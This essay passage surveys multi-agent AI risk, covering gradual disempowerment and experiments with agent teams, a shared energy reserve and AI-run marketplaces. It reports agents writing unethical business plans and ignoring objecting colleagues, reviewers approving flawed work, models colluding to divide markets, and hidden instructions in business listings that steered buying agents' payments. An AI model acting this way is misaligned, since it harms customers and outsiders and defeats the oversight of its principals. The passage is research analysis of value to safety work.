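In an earlier essay, Critch argued that no technical field, including alignment and AI safety, is certain to help humanity, because the result depends on who applies the ideas and how. Christiano has also become more worried, but about losing control of AI systems. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" and said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction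 warning* (2026).

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They argue that governments look after citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and could use AI to shape their culture to make it harder for them to organise. As people lost influence in one area, they could lose it faster in the others. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

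Critics answer that the convincing versions of this story depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people taking power from everyone else. They argue that people who own capital and have loyal AIs to invest it can keep up with the economy without working. Defenders reply that ownership depends on a state willing to protect it, and that people who live entirely on investments, unlike workers, could not earn a living if they lost what they own.

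Defenders also point to Britain, where officials collect taxes in the King's name although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. AI could leave people in a similar position, nominally in charge of institutions that no longer answer to them. One critic objected that the history of the English monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind.

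*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, since the upheaval could disrupt the companies and supply chains that AI development needs.

Much of the disagreement is about what a "solution" to one-to-one alignment includes. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it, would solve the problem. Another thought that even after complete technical success, nobody would know what to do with it. A defender of the 2025 paper accepted that the danger could not arise with aligned AI if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but thought it could if "aligned" meant doing what a developer wants and approves.

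If solving alignment means that an AI follows orders and warns of the consequences, a board can still cancel the meetings despite the warning. If the AI must also bargain well and return control on request, all without slowing its owner down, it becomes very hard to explain how the Production Web could arise. Even then, the AI could be given orders by an owner who did not mind humanity dying out.

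## What tests of interacting AI agents show, and what remedies are proposed

The Production Web is a hypothetical scenario, whereas experiments can show how real AI systems behave together. A fair test needs agents that are well aligned when they work alone, because otherwise a bad result may only mean that the individual agents were misaligned. The agents must also serve different principals, and the outcome must be one that those principals would reject. Harm to outsiders matters too, but agents can cause it while giving their principals exactly what they want.

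### A team with one client

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent using the same language model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wrote twelve tasks in which harmful choices can bring better business results. In ten, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan, and each request resembles conduct that a US federal agency has taken action against. In the other two, a software team builds a program to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other. The single agent got a list of the roles and had to imagine the discussion.

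With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better but scored worse on ethics. A panel of language models rated the ethics of the consultancy plans from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from the rules Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Refusals, which earned top marks, explained part of the gap, but it was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each plan also judged the teams' plans less ethical.

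One request came from a bank that earned more from poorer and minority customers, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer products. A team of agents instead recommended looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

The transcripts suggest two main causes. When a manager splits up a job, each agent sees only its own part, and any constraint missing from its instructions tends to be lost. For example, an agent assigned to project revenue does not consider who will pay it. Agents with broader roles did object, but the other agents ignored their emails, stopped writing to them and finished the plan without them.

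In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The software agents had to approve each other's work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. One reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method but still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues report that simple review does not close the gap, but give no figures for that experiment.

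The results varied across the five models. Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 cut the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, but two OpenAI models showed no general gap. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly even when it worked alone.

Opus 4.1 was fairly well aligned when working alone, averaging 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when it wrote a plan instead of refusing. But every agent in a team served one client's goal, so this is a single/multi case. The bank might also have liked its plan, since the harm fell on borrowers. The news client had more reason to complain, because its brief limited misinformation to 5 per cent and the team exceeded that. But the single agent exceeded it too.

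### Four users and one energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one language model each managed the electricity of one simulated user. Each user had a private battery, spare power by day and a shortage at night. Each agent was told to keep its own user's supply going throughout the run, and could add power to a shared reserve or draw from it. The agents were told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but were not asked to protect it. They could not communicate or see what the others took.

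The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refilled fastest when it was half full. After using their own spare power, the four users together still needed 11 kWh a night. In the main experiment, the researchers changed only the refill rate, setting the maximum daily refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in runs of 24 rounds. Including two extra conditions, the total was 180 runs.

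When the reserve could regain at least 11 kWh, the agents kept it at least half full, or very close to it. At 10 kWh, all three models let it fall below half, with average shortfalls of 13 to 36 per cent below that level. At 9.17 kWh, the shortfalls were 39 to 58 per cent, and the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs. The users then had to rely on the public grid, almost entirely in the second half of the run.

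They could have avoided this, since even at the slowest refill rate the gap between supply and demand started at 1.83 kWh a night, less than half a kWh per user. The researchers calculated that one planner acting for all four users could have preserved the reserve, and so could four selfish users who gave enough weight to their own future supply. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent, but did not help the other two models.

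Each user ended up with a less reliable supply, which a real principal would reject. It is much less clear that the agents were well aligned, because an agent that empties the reserve has done badly at its own job of keeping the power on. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they cannot separate poor planning from a failure to coordinate. Testing a single agent with its own reserve would have helped to distinguish the two. Agents that could talk might also have agreed on a limit.

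### Agents that trade for different people

Markets come closer to the many-to-many problem because buyers and sellers want different things. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market where some agents bought meals or building services for customers and others sold them for businesses. When a search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models got customers nearly the best possible result. In one test with ordinary search, showing the buying agents a hundred results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

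The buying agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a slower business could lose a sale even if its offer was better. A restaurant in this market would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food, which is a mild version of the pressure for speed in the Production Web. Some businesses also hid instructions to buying agents in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never fooled.

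Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives, so more capable agents might avoid many of these mistakes. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment could not show whether real people would notice the losses.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

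Anthropic also ran three trial versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

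People whose agent was Haiku did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to its results.

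Each agent in Project Deal represented a different person, and most seem to have served those people well enough, since 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. In this friendly market among colleagues, people with stronger agents gained at the expense of people with weaker ones, so the trial is not an example of everyone losing. It is more troubling that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Vanessa Kosoy hoped that people stuck in a bad outcome would ask their AIs for a better way to cooperate, but they would first have to realise that they were stuck.

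Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models running rival firms learned to divide markets between them without being told to collude. Such an arrangement benefits the firms at their customers' expense. Making AIs better at reaching deals could therefore help the firms in the Production Web escape their race, but it could also help them overcharge everyone else.

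### Does alignment carry over from one agent to many?

Großmann cites Shen and colleagues in arguing that AI systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. He argues that if a developer treats a model's alignment as a reason to release it, the model must stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If the developer has to test the group separately, the alignment of each model does not guarantee the alignment of the group. Aligning the group leaves the same problem at a larger scale, because the group must then deal with people, institutions and changing incentives.

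He acknowledges that the studies he cites define alignment in different ways, and that none shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This gap is serious because Paul Christiano's main objection to the Production Web was that its AIs were misaligned from the start, and Christiano could say the same of the teams that ignored their colleagues' warnings.

Improving the individual model from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly removed the teams' extra misconduct in two settings but left it unchanged in the third. Großmann is right that nobody should assume a group is safe because each model in it is safe. But these experiments do not show that groups of well-aligned agents usually go wrong.

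### Remedies for the failures seen so far

When a team of agents loses a constraint in dividing up the work, the obvious first step is to repeat the constraint in every agent's instructions and give one agent the authority to stop the whole job. Shen and colleagues suggest monitoring agents and rules for the whole organisation, but leave both to future work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) recommends methods that economists developed for employers who cannot watch their staff closely. A supervising agent could screen other agents before giving them work, monitor what they do and reward good results. These methods could help if an agent secretly pursues its own goals, but they would help less with the teams in the consultancy experiment, where agents went wrong simply by concentrating on their own part of the job.

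To limit the use of shared resources, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can preserve such resources by monitoring their use and gradually increasing penalties. The agents in the energy experiment could do neither, and the researchers tested no remedy. Enforcement may also prevent collusion better than instructions do. Pierucci and colleagues report that telling agents not to collude can fail when they benefit from colluding, while outside rules enforced as the agents act can reduce collusion.

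A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding offers for a few minutes and releasing them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. Those models might therefore compare offers fairly if all the offers arrived at once.

### Four directions for research

In 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed four directions for research on multi/multi delegation. One is to work out how much computing power, data or other capacity a group would need to build an AI that humanity could not control. Groups above that threshold would have to register and accept outside audits, much as some American farm regulations apply only to farms above a certain size. If the threshold were published, many groups might stop just below it, and a malicious group would learn what it needed to acquire.

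Another research direction is to teach AI systems the unwritten rules of the society they work in. In Critch and Krueger's example, Alice is buying goods for her employer and offers Bob's company a price that Bob knows is far too high. Bob's company would profit, but he refuses because Alice is betraying her employer. An AI in Bob's place that only maximized the company's profits would accept the deal.

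*AgentCity* (2026) proposes written rules instead. People write the top layer, which agents cannot change, and each lower layer must comply with the one above it. The rules run as code on a blockchain, a shared digital record. The design addresses the problem that people can see only some of the connections between agents, since one company cannot inspect what happens inside another. Written rules are easier to check than learned ones, but they cover only the cases their authors thought of, whereas Bob turned down the deal without having read any rule against it.

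Critch and Krueger also want to stop people from modifying AI systems in ways that make the whole group unsafe. Developers could disguise a system's code and restrict access to the hardware needed to study it. Shen and colleagues found some evidence for the danger when they added agents instructed to ignore ethics to ordinary teams. Even a few of these agents lowered the ethics scores without a matching gain for the business. However, Großmann cites research showing that people can relatively easily remove safety training from models whose weights are public. Strong protection could also prevent people from repairing a system that has gone wrong.

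The last direction is to find roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with an AI. Critch and Krueger imagine a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. To keep up with her competitors in search rankings, she lets a marketing firm choose the layout, then choose the headlines, and finally write every post. People may lose such roles because they are slower than software or make worse decisions. They also cannot prove what they intend to do, whereas programs can read each other's code.

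Critch proved in 2019 that this openness can let programs cooperate even when each would do better by cheating, as with the two boards deciding whether to keep their check-ins. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem explains why these proofs can exist even though each program's choice depends on the other's. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the claim itself. With enough computing time, both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

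People cannot join such an arrangement directly, so an economy that relied on it might shut them out. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with a program that imitates a person's decisions and checking whether an AI would keep cooperating with it. This test would be useful only if the program predicted the person's decisions very well. They also warn that the same research could produce AI systems that deal reliably with each other but badly with people.
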